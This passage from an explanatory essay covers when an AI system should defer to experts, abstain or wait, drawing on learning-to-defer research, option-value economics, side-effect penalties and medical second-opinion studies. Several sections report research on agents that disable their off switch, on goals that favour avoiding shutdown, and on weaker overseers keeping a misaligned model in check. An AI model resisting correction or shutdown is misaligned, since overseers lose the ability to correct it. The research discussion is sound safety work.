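The program's reason for refusing a case is only a clue to whether the expert can answer it. Hendrickx and colleagues also count a case as ambiguous if the model is too simple for the task or lacks a relevant input, such as the patient's age, and a doctor may find such a case easy. A disease that is new to the program may also be new to the doctor. The three-way rule therefore still needs an estimate of how often the expert is right about the cases the program refuses.

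The type of model limits which refusals are possible. An ordinary classifier learns the boundaries between answers but not how common each kind of input is, so it can detect ambiguity but not novelty. A program that only measures how close a case is to the training data has the opposite limitation. A model of inputs and answers together can detect both but is hard to train when there are many inputs.

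Franc and Paplham propose a rule under which a model refuses to answer only because of learner ignorance. The rule uses regret, which is how much more the model is expected to lose than an ideal model that knows the true probabilities. On an ambiguous scan, both models would be wrong half of the time, so the regret is zero and the model answers. On a clear scan that the model cannot read, it would still be wrong half of the time but the ideal model would never be wrong, so the regret is 0.5 and the model refuses. This is a good test for when to ask a knowledgeable overseer, but it would be a dangerous rule for when to stay silent, because it lets the assistant give a confident-looking answer to a question that nobody can answer.

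### How the rules are trained

Engineers cannot easily train a system to minimise its number of errors directly. A small adjustment usually leaves that number unchanged, so it doesn't show which way to adjust next. They use a surrogate loss instead, a smooth substitute that should lead to the same decisions. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, introduced the standard one. The model gets an extra output, "defer", alongside its possible answers. All outputs are positive shares that add up to 1, and the loss for each training case is

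−log(share of the true answer) − [1 if the expert was right, 0 if not] × log(share of "defer").

Over many similar cases, the loss is lowest when each answer's share is proportional to its chance of being correct and the share of "defer" is proportional to the expert's chance of being right. If "operate" is correct 60% of the time, "do not operate" is correct 40% of the time and the expert is right 90% of the time, dividing each number by their total gives shares of 32% for "operate", 21% for "do not operate" and 47% for "defer". "Defer" has the largest share, so the system hands over, as the ideal rule requires.

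Each additional expert gets its own output. Abstention works the same way, because Mao treats it as deferral to an expert with a constant cost. Each option's proportion is then one minus its average cost. With the 55% expert from the first table, the proportions are 0.6 for "operate", 0.4 for "do not operate", 0.5 for handing over and 0.7 for abstaining, so the system abstains.

The theoretical guarantee for this loss, Bayes consistency, means that a system which minimises the surrogate perfectly, with no limit on the functions it can represent, also makes the best possible decisions. Real networks can represent only some functions, so Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) construct losses for several experts with a second guarantee. If some model of the type in use could achieve zero loss, training will find one that does. But zero loss is possible only if, in every case, the model or at least one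 expert is right, so this guarantee does not cover shared ignorance. For one of their losses, they also prove a bound that holds without this condition.

### Experts who need more information

An expert who cannot help now may be able to help after seeing a test result. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026), the system chooses an expert and a source of information together. For each expert, it finds the source with the lowest sum of expected error and fee, including the option of buying nothing, and then compares the experts.

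Suppose the doctor who is right 55% of the time would be right 90% of the time after a blood test with a fee of 0.1. Handing over without the test has an expected loss of 0.5. With the test, the expected loss is 0.25 (0.1 for errors, 0.05 for handing over and 0.1 for the test), which is less than the 0.3 for abstaining. A source is worth buying for a given expert only if it reduces the expected loss from errors by more than its fee. If the AI hands over to this doctor, the test is worth buying at any fee below 0.35, but handing over with the test beats abstaining only if the fee is below 0.15.

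Montreuil and colleagues prove that training such a system by multiplying a loss for choosing the expert by a loss for choosing the source can select the wrong expert. In their example, one expert has a penalty of 0.10 without extra information and 0.90 with it, while another has a penalty of 0.20 either way. The first is better because the system can consult it without acquiring the extra information. With one common choice of loss, however, each expert's score is twice the square root of the product of its two penalties, which gives 0.60 for the first and 0.40 for the second. Training then selects the second expert, because the first expert's score includes the 0.90 penalty, which the system would never incur.

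Their own method avoids this error and did slightly better than the main alternative in tests on fact-checking and fraud detection. For example, its average cost was 0.576 rather than 0.584 for fact-checking at one fee level, and 0.253 rather than 0.258 for fraud detection at another. All the experts in these tests were computer models. The system also has to choose the source before seeing any of the information, so it cannot order a second test based on the result of the first.

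### Testing whether experts know anything more

Before building a deferral system, one can check whether the experts know anything that the model does not. Comparing accuracy is not enough, because an expert may have useful extra information but use the rest of the evidence badly. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, developed a statistical test for such extra information and applied it to 3,617 emergency patients with acute bleeding in the stomach or bowel.

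Doctors decided whether to admit each patient. The researchers compared their decisions with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk based on nine characteristics such as blood pressure and pulse. They counted admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to be readmitted within 30 days. About 42% of patients had one of these outcomes.

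| Who is admitted | Share of patients admitted | Correct decisions | Patients with an adverse outcome who were admitted | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' choice | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

Judged by correct decisions alone, the doctors did worse than either version of the score. A deferral rule based on overall accuracy would never consult them. (The doctors were probably not trying to maximise this number, since missing a serious bleed is much worse than an unnecessary night in hospital.)

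The test pairs patients who are identical on all nine characteristics, then swaps the doctors' decisions within each pair at random. If the doctors know nothing beyond those characteristics, the swaps should remove errors as often as they add them. Among 1,000 such pairs, 42 swaps would have added errors and only 2 would have removed any. The other swaps made no difference because the two patients had the same decision or the same outcome. None of 1,000 randomly swapped datasets matched the doctors' real performance. The doctors therefore knew something that the score did not include, possibly whether a patient was taking blood thinners, so their observations were not redundant in the sense used in the off-switch game.

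This is strong evidence, and because it rests on patients' outcomes rather than other doctors' opinions, a mistake shared by all doctors would not count as knowledge. But it shows only that the doctors have some extra information, not which patients it helps with. A program that read the full medical record might have the same information. A negative result from a small sample would also prove little. With only 100 pairs, the test gave a p-value of 0.061, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05. Alur and colleagues also warn that their method does not account for decisions that affect the outcome, as when early treatment prevents a death.

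### When the estimates are wrong

The three-way rule needs a record of how often the expert was right. For questions about values, the only record may be the overseer's own answers. If the learner treats those answers as the truth, the overseer is right by definition, the penalty for handing over is always 0.05, and the learner never abstains. Comparing one overseer with another avoids this but misses the mistakes they share.

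Even where the truth is available, data on each expert are often scarce. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) notes that human labels are expensive, and that having so little data makes accuracy estimates coarse and ties between experts frequent. Suppose a doctor was right in 18 of 20 similar cases. Her estimated accuracy is 90%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%. The three-way rule depends on whether her accuracy is above 75%, and 20 cases are too few to tell.

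An expert's accuracy can also change during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The share of healthy patients they correctly cleared fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. If these were the expert's chances of being right, the three-way rule should hand over uncertain cases in the early morning and abstain on them in the late morning. A system that had learned only the average, about 77%, would keep handing them over.

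Their remedy, a network that takes the expert's recent record into account, outperformed standard deferral in simulations with experts whose accuracy drifted. However, the system gets feedback on the expert's accuracy only for the cases it hands over. If it stops handing over cases because the expert is tired, it can't detect when she has recovered. Occasionally handing over a case to check would help. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) studies the related problem of experts whose reliability and availability change from one case to the next.

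Changed conditions can also make a model's confidence a poor guide to its accuracy. A system that refuses its least confident cases should become more accurate on the rest. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) tested this on film recommendations, with confidence based on the number of earlier ratings. Refusal worked when the problem was that some users or films had few ratings. When people's tastes had changed over time, making refusal stricter lowered accuracy at three of the steps, no better than refusing at random. A thousand old ratings can make a system confident about preferences that people no longer have. Basing confidence on ensemble disagreement or the age of the ratings instead reduced these reversals to one or two.

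### Guarantees for asking a mentor

Some theoretical results guarantee more than good average performance. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that must either act or ask a mentor in every round. When asked, the mentor shows what they would do. Each action has some chance of avoiding an irreparable disaster, and the product of these chances over all rounds is the overall chance of staying safe. The agent never observes these chances, so it can learn only from the mentor.

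They first show that, in the worst case, an agent that asks in a shrinking share of rounds is almost certain to cause a disaster, even if the mentor could always avoid one. They then show that if the mentor's decisions follow a rule from a known class that is simple enough to learn, the agent can ask less and less often while the gap between its overall chance of staying safe and the mentor's shrinks to zero.

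The proofs also assume that what the mentor did in one case is nearly as good in a similar one. This assumption fails if two patients have almost identical scans but need opposite treatments, unless the agent also sees what distinguishes them.

The guarantee is relative to the mentor, who may be fallible. Suppose the mentor has a 99.9% chance of avoiding disaster in each round. Over 1,000 rounds, the mentor and an agent that matched it perfectly would each have only a 37% chance of staying safe. Over 10,000 rounds, the mentor's chance falls to about 0.005%. Even a reckless agent's chance could then be at most 0.005 percentage points lower than the mentor's, so the guarantee gives no assurance of safety. It protects people only if the mentor nearly always knows a safe action. The agent in this model also can't abstain, so when the mentor can't judge a case either, the agent has to copy the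 mentor's guess or make its own.

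## Waiting and keeping options open

Rules for deferring and abstaining decide each case using what people know today. When neither the AI nor its overseer knows the answer, it may be better to wait until somebody knows more. Economists worked out in the 1970s what such a delay is worth.

### Option value

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) study irreversible choices. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. A planner who doesn't know what a forest is worth might build the road if it is worth more than the forest's expected value. Henry proved that planners who do this make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind risk. They overlook that keeping the forest lets them decide again next year, when they may know more about its value,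 while destroying it is permanent.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, compares two planners who have left the land alone for now. One will learn the true values before choosing how to use it later. The other has to choose on expected values, as Fisher admits to having done himself. The difference is

option value = average of max(U, 0) − max(average of U, 0),

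where U is the value of going ahead and 0 is the value of leaving things as they are. For the operation, this is 6 − 2 = 4, the same as the gain from deferring to a doctor who knows the outcome. The patient benefits equally whether the knowledge comes from another person or from waiting.

Option value, like the value of other free information, is never negative. It is zero if no possible answer would change the decision. For example, if the operation were worth either +10 or +2, the doctor would operate in both cases, so finding out which would have no value.

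Waiting can also be better than committing to leave things alone. In an example from the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, keeping a forest permanently is worth 320 if it turns out to be valuable and 60 if not, while keeping it for now and clearing it later is worth 140. If both cases are equally likely, a promise never to clear the forest is worth 190 on average. Waiting to find out is worth 230 on average, because the forest is kept if it is valuable and cleared if not.

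The OECD chapter states that waiting has no benefit if the ignorance cannot be resolved. It also reports very different estimates of how much option value matters in practice. For forests in Costa Rica, it mattered much less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count benefits to the rest of the world. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, respondents valued another year to learn at more than 75% of what they would pay on average.

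### How long to wait

Suppose that postponing the operation costs the patient c, for example in pain, and that the answer arrives before the doctor has to decide with probability L. If it arrives, the choice is worth 6. If it doesn't, the doctor operates on present knowledge, which is worth 2. Waiting is therefore worth

6L + 2(1 − L) − c = 2 + 4L − c.

Waiting is better than operating now only if 4L is greater than c, where L is the chance of getting an answer and c is the loss from waiting. If c is 1, L has to be above 25%. If nobody will ever learn the answer, L is 0 and waiting loses c.

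Economists use "option value" for both the value of learning while the choice stays open (here 4L) and the net value of keeping it open (here 4L − c). *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes the two. An assistant that reported only the first would make waiting look too attractive.

If the new evidence is right only with probability q, the 4 becomes 10q − 6, which is also the gain from deferring to a doctor who follows an equally accurate signal. For a second scan that is right 80% of the time, 10q − 6 is 2, so the scan is worth waiting for only if 2L is greater than c.

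Often the doctor can keep waiting until the answer arrives. If it arrives with probability L each week and each week of waiting lowers the value by c, the average wait is 1/L weeks, so waiting for the answer is worth 6 − c/L. This is more than 2 when 4L > c, the same condition as before.

With shared ignorance, though, people may not know whether there is an answer to find. Suppose there is an even chance that further tests could settle the question and, if they could, a 20% chance each week that they will. Each week of waiting loses 0.3 in value. At first L is 10%, so 4L is 0.4 and waiting is worthwhile. But every week without an answer makes it less likely that the tests can provide one. After three weeks L is down to 6.8% and 4L to 0.27, which is less than 0.3, so the doctor should operate.

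The benefit of waiting also depends on how hard a mistake is to undo. Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs only one way. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* treats reversibility as a matter of degree. If surgeons could repair a failed operation so that the patient lost 3 instead of 10, operating now would be worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 3 = 4.8. Knowing the outcome first would still be worth 6, so the gain from waiting would fall from 4L to 1.2L.

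### When the goal becomes known later

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) applies a similar idea to a machine that acts at every step. In its delayed specification assistance games, the machine starts with a list of possible goals and their probabilities. At a random time, the human announces the true goal, and the machine pursues it from then on. Before that, the machine cannot learn more about the goal. The paper compares the machine to a taxi driver without a passenger, who should wait within easy reach of many likely customers.

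They prove that the machine's expected result has two parts. One is the reward it collects before the announcement, averaged over the possible goals. The other is how well it can then serve the announced goal from wherever it happens to be, again averaged over the goals. If the announcement comes with a fixed probability p at each step, the machine should act as though its reward in situation s were

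(1 − p) × average reward in s + p × average best future value from s,

and should discount later steps by an extra factor of 1 − p. A high p makes it worth staying flexible. If the announcement never comes, the machine can do no better than maximise the average reward.

In these games, the human knows the goal from the start but gives no hint of it before the announcement. The machine would face exactly the same problem if the human discovered the goal only when announcing it, so the games also fit cases where neither knows the goal at first but the human will learn it later. They fit less well when people find out what they like by trying things, because the games require that the machine's actions not affect when the announcement comes.

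### Penalties for closing off options

Planning for every possible goal is impractical outside small examples. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers developed a simpler approach, in which the machine pursues the goal it was given but is penalized for changing what it could do later.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare the current situation with a baseline, such as what would have happened if the machine had done nothing. Their penalty is

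relative reachability penalty = average over all situations s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0),

where R is 1 if the machine can still get to s and 0 if it cannot. (In another version, R also shrinks with the number of steps needed.) The machine's total reward is its task reward minus β times the penalty, where β here sets the strength of the penalty. A robot can then break eggs for an omelette, which earns a large reward, but will walk around a vase to avoid breaking it.

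The penalty grows with the damage. In a room with two different vases, both can be intact, only the first, only the second, or neither. Breaking one vase leaves two of these four situations reachable, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking both leaves one, for a penalty of 0.75. An older measure depended only on whether the machine could get back to the baseline, so it gave the maximum penalty of 1 in both cases. In a test that involved moving a box, a robot with the older penalty pushed the box irreversibly into a corner, while one with the new penalty took a slightly longer route to avoid this.

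The choice of baseline matters as much. If the baseline is the starting situation, the machine has an incentive to prevent changes that other people make. In a simulated restaurant, it took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a customer could eat it. If the baseline is a world in which the machine never acted, it may undo what it was rewarded for doing. After earning a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt, it put the vase back to break, as the vase would have if the machine had never acted. Krakovna and colleagues avoided both problems with a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step.

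Attainable utility preservation, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaces situations with a set of extra goals. Let Qᵢ(a) be how well the machine could serve extra goal i after taking action a. Then

penalty(a) = sum over i of |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)|,

adjusted reward = task reward − λ × penalty(a) / sum of Qᵢ(doing nothing).

Suppose doing nothing would leave the machine able to score 10, 6 and 4 on three extra goals, and an action changes these scores to 10, 2 and 5. The penalty is 0 + 4 + 1 = 5, or 0.25 after dividing by 20, the sum of the do-nothing scores. With λ at 0.67, the penalty lowers the action's reward by about 0.17.

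The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, because a machine that disables its off switch can serve almost any goal better than one that people have shut down. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage the machine from disabling the switch. Results from five small grid worlds show the difference between the two penalties.

| Behaviour to avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | Attainable utility, losses only | Attainable utility |
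|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner | Failed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Bumping into a person | Failed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Disabling the off switch | Failed | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Rescuing a vase, then letting it break | Passed | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Stopping a pallet meant for a person | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed |

The version of relative reachability in the table used the never-acted baseline. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tests if it used their design choices instead. Their own method passed all five only when the machine could plan ahead with a perfect model of its world. A version of their method that learned by trial and error disabled the off switch, because it compared only one step at a time and missed most of the delayed effect.

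The extra goals were random, and as few as five were enough. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then used a much larger and more chaotic simulation, where preserving the ability to serve a single random goal prevented many side effects. This probably works because many goals need the same things, such as unbroken equipment, so preserving the ability to serve one goal helps preserve the ability to serve others.

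The 2022 work on delayed specification tested this more directly. The machine acted for ten steps and then switched to one of 1,000 random, unseen goals. In the world with the crate, a machine with the penalty did better than one without it for 780 of the goals. In the world with the person, it did better for only 493, although its average score was slightly higher. So keeping options open doesn't help with every goal that might turn out to be right.

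### Newer versions

Work since 2025 has kept the basic idea but changed how the penalty is calculated. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the stepwise baseline but penalises only harmful effects. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the extra goals with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller AI models or simple checks. To calculate an action's penalty, they add up how far each overseer's score for the action is from its score for a cautious default, such as doing nothing or deferring.

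Their method also adjusts the strength of the penalty during use. After each action, the new strength is

λ + η × (loss − α),

where the loss is between 0 and 1, α is the rate of harm that people are willing to accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. If α is 5%, one harmful action with a loss of 1 raises λ as much as 19 harmless ones lower it. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of harm approaches the target or falls below it, provided the default is safe enough. In tests on software repair, weaker overseers kept a stronger, deliberately misaligned model in check. In text-based games, the method greatly reduced unethical actions while preserving reward. The measured rates of harm were close to the targets in both.

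The guarantee covers an average, so it does not rule out a first irreversible mistake. The method also has to observe the harm after each action. If neither the assistant nor the doctor can tell whether a treatment was a mistake, the recorded loss may be zero, which would weaken the penalty.

For language models that use tools, designers can instead have the model ask for confirmation before it does something irreversible. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) found that small models learned to do this with the tools used in their training. But models that had not seen descriptions of the tools' effects learned to rely on the tools' names, and lost much of the habit when given new tools. One of the training methods therefore includes the effects in each tool's description.

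### Which options, and whose

Relative reachability gives every situation equal weight, so losing the ability to move a crate one square counts as much as losing the ability to help a patient walk. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning the weights from human feedback. This works only if people already know roughly what will matter, and an ignorant overseer may not. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli acknowledge that the probabilities of the possible goals are hard to specify. Using random goals avoids the need to choose, but the test with 1,000 goals showed that the protection is uneven.

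A harder problem is that these penalties measure what the machine can do, not what people can do. Turner (2022) proves in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that, in a range of situations, most goals favour keeping one's own options open and not being switched off. A machine waiting to hear its true goal has the same incentive, because it can serve that goal only if it is still running. The paper on delayed specification warns that such a machine might prevent people from correcting it, or move too far away for them to reach.

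A hospital assistant could keep its own options open, with access to every record and instrument, while the patient's last chance of treatment passes. A penalty based on its own abilities wouldn't count this loss unless one of its extra goals depended on the patient's treatment. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) therefore proposes protecting the future of the person receiving care. The machine first rules out actions that are unacceptable for that person, then pursues its own objective using only the actions that remain. This seems the better starting point for value learning, although designers still have to decide which of the person's options matter.

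### When waiting does harm

The patient's condition may get worse during a delay, and some opportunities disappear. Suppose that, with probability h, the operation becomes impossible before anyone can decide, an outcome worth 0 to the patient. Ignoring any other downside of delay, waiting is worth (1 − h) × (2 + 4L). If L, the chance of an answer, is 50%, waiting is better than operating now as long as h is below 50%. If L is only 10%, h has to be below about 17%.

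Doing nothing can also be an irreversible choice. The OECD chapter describes the same conflict in climate policy, where spending on emission cuts and damage from warming are both irreversible. The argument for keeping options open applies to both losses, so deciding whether to wait also requires an estimate of each.

Side-effect penalties can miss this kind of harm. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, a car on a winding road will crash if it does nothing at any moment. Spilling coffee is no loss compared with a crash, so the car isn't penalized for it. Following the road would be a better baseline, but designers would have to define a suitable default for each task. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) deliberately leaves out bad outcomes of the default, because the machine didn't cause them. That stops a machine from interfering in other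 people's affairs, but a medical assistant should take into account that a patient may get worse because nobody acted.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers when to launch AI systems far more capable than humans. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who can put off risky surgery in the hope of a safer method but may die of the disease first. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without such systems and 1,400 years if they are launched successfully. Launching then raises life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

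When safety research can lower the risk over time, the best delay depends on how fast the risk falls. The best delay is longest when progress is moderate, because a short wait is enough if progress is quick and waiting achieves little if it is very slow. When the risk is extremely high and hardly falls, in the model it is best never to launch. Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today, and notes that much longer delays can be justified if future generations count too.

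### When nobody can learn more

If L is zero, the choice is between operating now and not operating at all. One approach is to average over the possible outcomes or values. The average for operating is 2, so this approach favors operating. Another approach, worst-case choice, compares the worst result of each option. Operating could lose 10 and not operating loses nothing, so this rule rejects the operation.

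Averaging uses everything people know, including the probabilities, and tends to do well over many similar decisions. Operating on 100 independent patients with these odds has an expected total of +200 and only about a 2% chance of a total below zero. Worst-case choice would rule out all 100 operations, even if each had a 99.9% chance of success.

Worst-case choice also depends heavily on which possibilities someone thought to list. Suppose the untreated bone has a 1% chance of a serious infection worth −20. This lowers the average for not operating by only 0.2, but it makes the worst outcome of not operating worse than the worst outcome of operating, so the worst-case choice becomes surgery. Worst-case choice can even rule out waiting when an answer is certain to come. In the original example, the worst result of waiting is to lose c and then learn that the operation would fail, which is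 worse than refusing the operation at once.

The case for caution is strongest when the probabilities are mostly guesses. If the true chance of success could be anywhere from 40% to 80%, the operation's expected value could be anywhere from −2 to +6. A milder cautious rule judges the operation by the lowest expected value in this range, rather than by its worst single outcome, and would reject it. If good evidence narrowed the chance of success to between 55% and 65%, the lowest expected value would be +1 and the rule would accept the operation. Strict worst-case choice would still reject it, because failure would still be possible.

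Caution also makes sense when a loss would end any chance to recover, since later successes cannot make up for it. A good average over 100 patients also does little to help the one who has to live with a failed operation.

When a patient is unsure of her values rather than the facts, the average also depends on an exchange rate between mobility and freedom from pain, which she may not have. Suppose the +10 is the operation's value if she turns out to care most about mobility, and the −10 is its value if she cares most about avoiding pain. Measuring the second value in units half as large would make it −20 and lower the average from +2 to −2, reversing the recommendation even though nothing about the patient has changed. Worst-case choice also compares numbers across the two scales, so it can have the same problem, although in this example it rejects the operation either way.

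For a single irreversible operation, the patient's attitude to risk is a reasonable basis for choosing between the rules. She may be able to say how much risk she would accept even if she cannot say how she would feel about the result, so the assistant can still usefully ask her about risk when nobody can improve the prediction of the outcome.

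## Second opinions and escalation in medicine

A hospital will usually ask another doctor before it accepts that nobody can predict how an operation will turn out. This is a form of escalation, which means passing a case to another judge or a more expert one. Escalation helps if the next judge knows something the first one doesn't, and medical researchers have measured how often that happens.

### How often doctors differ

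*Extent of diagnostic agreement among medical referrals* (Van Such, Lohr and colleagues, 2017) covers 286 patients whom primary-care practices had referred to an academic medical center. The diagnosis stayed the same in 12% of cases, became more precise in 66% and changed to a distinctly different one in 21%. These cases were hard enough to refer, so the figures don't show how often doctors misdiagnose patients in general.

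Second opinions seem to change treatments more often than diagnoses. Burger, Westerink and Vrijsen (2020), in *Outcomes of second opinions in general internal medicine*, studied 173 patients at a hospital in Utrecht. Only 13% received a new diagnosis but 56% received a new treatment, so at least 43% changed treatment without a new diagnosis. *Second opinions for spinal surgery* describes a study in which the second opinion confirmed the diagnosis for 53% of patients but the need for surgery in only 143 of 425 cases (34%). In studies like these, the second doctor may have new test results or a different view of which risks are worth running.

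*Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015) isolated differences in judgement by giving doctors identical evidence. Each of 115 American pathologists read 60 slides from a set of 240 breast biopsies, with one slide per case. The researchers compared these readings with the diagnoses of three experts. The experts had first read every slide alone, then discussed those they disagreed on until they settled on one answer, a procedure known as adjudication.

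The pathologists agreed with the panel 75.3% of the time, but the rate depended heavily on the diagnosis. Atypia means abnormal cells that raise the risk of later cancer, and ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) means cancerous cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts.

| Panel's final diagnosis | Pathologists' readings that matched it | Panel members' own first readings that matched it |
|---|---|---|
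| Benign without atypia | 87% | 91% |
| Atypia | 48% | 80% |
| DCIS | 84% | 97% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | 97% |

Of 27 pathologists who read one of the atypia slides, 13 called it atypia, 9 called it benign and 5 called it DCIS.

The panel's answer is also uncertain. Its members agreed unanimously on only 75% of the slides before discussion, and Elmore and colleagues acknowledge that there is no evidence that the panel predicts patients' outcomes better than the other pathologists do. Breast tissue varies continuously from harmless to malignant, so some slides lie close to a boundary between two categories. The images of those slides may contain nothing more for a better pathologist to find.

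### What a second reader adds

Elmore, Tosteson and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of 12 strategies for obtaining second opinions to improve interpretation*, used the same readings to simulate second opinions. They formed more than five million combinations of a slide and three of its readers. If the first two readers agreed, their diagnosis stood. If they disagreed, the third reader decided between them, and if all three differed, the middle diagnosis counted. They counted any difference from the panel's diagnosis as an error.

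| Cases that get a second opinion | Error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 24.7% |
| Those first read as invasive cancer | 23.9% |
| Those for which the first pathologist wanted one or a policy required one | 19.2% |
| All | 18.1% |
| All, using only pathologists who see at least ten breast biopsies a week | 14.3% |

About two thirds of American pathology laboratories have a policy on second opinions, and most of these policies require one for new diagnoses of invasive cancer. These cases have the highest stakes, but pathologists already agree on them, so a second reading rarely changes the diagnosis. Also rereading the cases that pathologists themselves found doubtful achieved five sixths of the improvement from rereading every case. A learner that escalates only high-stakes cases would likewise request reviews that rarely change the answer and miss some cases where it is in doubt.

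Experience also matters. The pathologists in the last row had an error rate of 21.5% when they worked alone, compared with 26.4% for those who saw fewer biopsies. But even with second opinions for every case, two separate teams would give the same slide the same diagnosis only 79.3% of the time, up from 70.4% for two pathologists reading alone.

Atypia remained the hardest category. Its error rate was 52.2% with one reader and stayed above 34% under every strategy. Some of the improvement came from the tie-break. In 12% of the simulated atypia readings, three pathologists gave three different answers. The simulation then used the middle answer, which was nearly always atypia, so it counted nearly all of these disagreements as correct diagnoses.

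### Whether doctors know when they are unsure

Escalating doubtful cases works only if doctors notice their doubt. In the 2015 biopsy study, pathologists matched the panel on 79% of the slides they felt confident about and 60% of the others. They matched it on 82% of the slides for which they wanted no second opinion and 63% of those for which they wanted one. Their doubt was therefore a sign that an error was more likely, but because they were usually not in doubt, almost half of all errors were on slides for which they wanted no second opinion.

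Other studies find a much weaker link. In *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, accuracy fell from 65% on easy cases to 40% on difficult ones, while average confidence fell by only about 15%. Differences in interns' confidence explained 18% of the variation in their accuracy on easy cases and 2% on difficult ones. Feedback strengthened this relationship on easy cases but not on difficult ones. *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* reports that medical residents wanted to consult further resources for 68% of their wrong diagnoses and 59% of their correct ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

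These results conflict less than they appear to, because the biopsy figures compare cases and the weak correlations among interns compare people. A doctor may well know which of her own cases are harder, even if confident doctors are hardly more accurate than hesitant ones. The residents also found cases more complex when they got them wrong. *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience*, a study of facial skin lesions, found that accuracy roughly followed doctors' ratings of a case's difficulty but not their confidence. A learner should probably ask each overseer which cases are hardest, and should not assume that the most confident overseer knows the most.

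### Predicting doubt from the image

A program might also find the doubtful cases that doctors miss. Raghu and colleagues tried this with photographs of the retina, which doctors grade from 1 (no diabetic eye disease) to 5 (the most advanced form). A patient with a grade of 3 or more needs to see a specialist at once. Between one and three doctors graded most of the photographs, and for more than 20% of them the doctors disagreed about whether the patient needed a specialist.

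The researchers kept 20% of the patients for testing. All their programs used Inception-v3, an image network already trained on ordinary photographs. The researchers again compared the classifier method with direct prediction. The best direct programs added a small network that used Inception-v3's internal representation of a photograph to predict whether disagreement would be high or low.

They measured disagreement both as the chance that two grades differ and as the variance of the grades, which treats a 1 and a 5 as further apart than a 1 and a 2. Each program's score was again how often it ranked two photographs correctly, known as the area under the curve. For variance, the direct approach scored 74.8% and the classifier 70.6%. For the chance that two grades differ, the direct approach scored 78.1%, the original classifier 73.4%, and an improved classifier 76.6%. The direct approach's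 higher scores fit their theorem about information that doctors have and the program lacks, though its lead over the improved classifier is small.

Disagreement matters most when it signals that the usual diagnosis is wrong. Raghu and colleagues tested this on a small set of photographs. Each typically had more than ten grades from individual doctors, many of them specialists, and one adjudicated grade from three doctors. The programs had to predict when the majority grade would differ from the adjudicated one. The best direct program scored 81.0% and the best classifier 79.0%. Where the majority saw no disease, the scores were 84.6% and 81.3%. The programs could therefore give some warning when most of the doctors shared a mistake, at least if discussion could correct it.

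Both kinds of program also ranked photographs by how far the individual doctors' grades were from the adjudicated grade. The direct programs did this about as well as a sample of five doctors' grades would, and the classifiers about as well as a sample of four.

Doctors can disagree even when the answer can be known. They unanimously gave one photograph a 1 and were widely split over another, but adjudication gave both a 1. A vote would have recorded the disagreement that discussion resolved.

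### When a further opinion is worth having

Like waiting, a second opinion is worth its price only if it might change the decision. Take the operation that is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Suppose that a doctor predicts the outcome correctly 58% of the time, whether the operation would succeed or fail. If she says "no", the chance of success falls to

0.6 × 0.42 / (0.6 × 0.42 + 0.4 × 0.58) = 52%.

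Operating is still worth about 0.4, so the patient should have the operation whatever she says. Her opinion is worth nothing.

Now suppose that two such doctors judge the case independently. Both say "no" to an operation that would fail in 0.4 × 0.58² = 13.5% of all cases, and to one that would succeed in 0.6 × 0.42² = 10.6%. After a double "no", failure is more likely than success, and it is better not to operate. The two opinions together are worth

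10 × (0.1346 − 0.1058) = 0.29.

If the second doctor just copies the first, the second "no" adds no information, and the pair is worth nothing again.

Partial copying reduces the value in proportion. If ρ is the correlation between the two doctors' errors, the pair is worth

10 × (0.0287 − 0.0487ρ),

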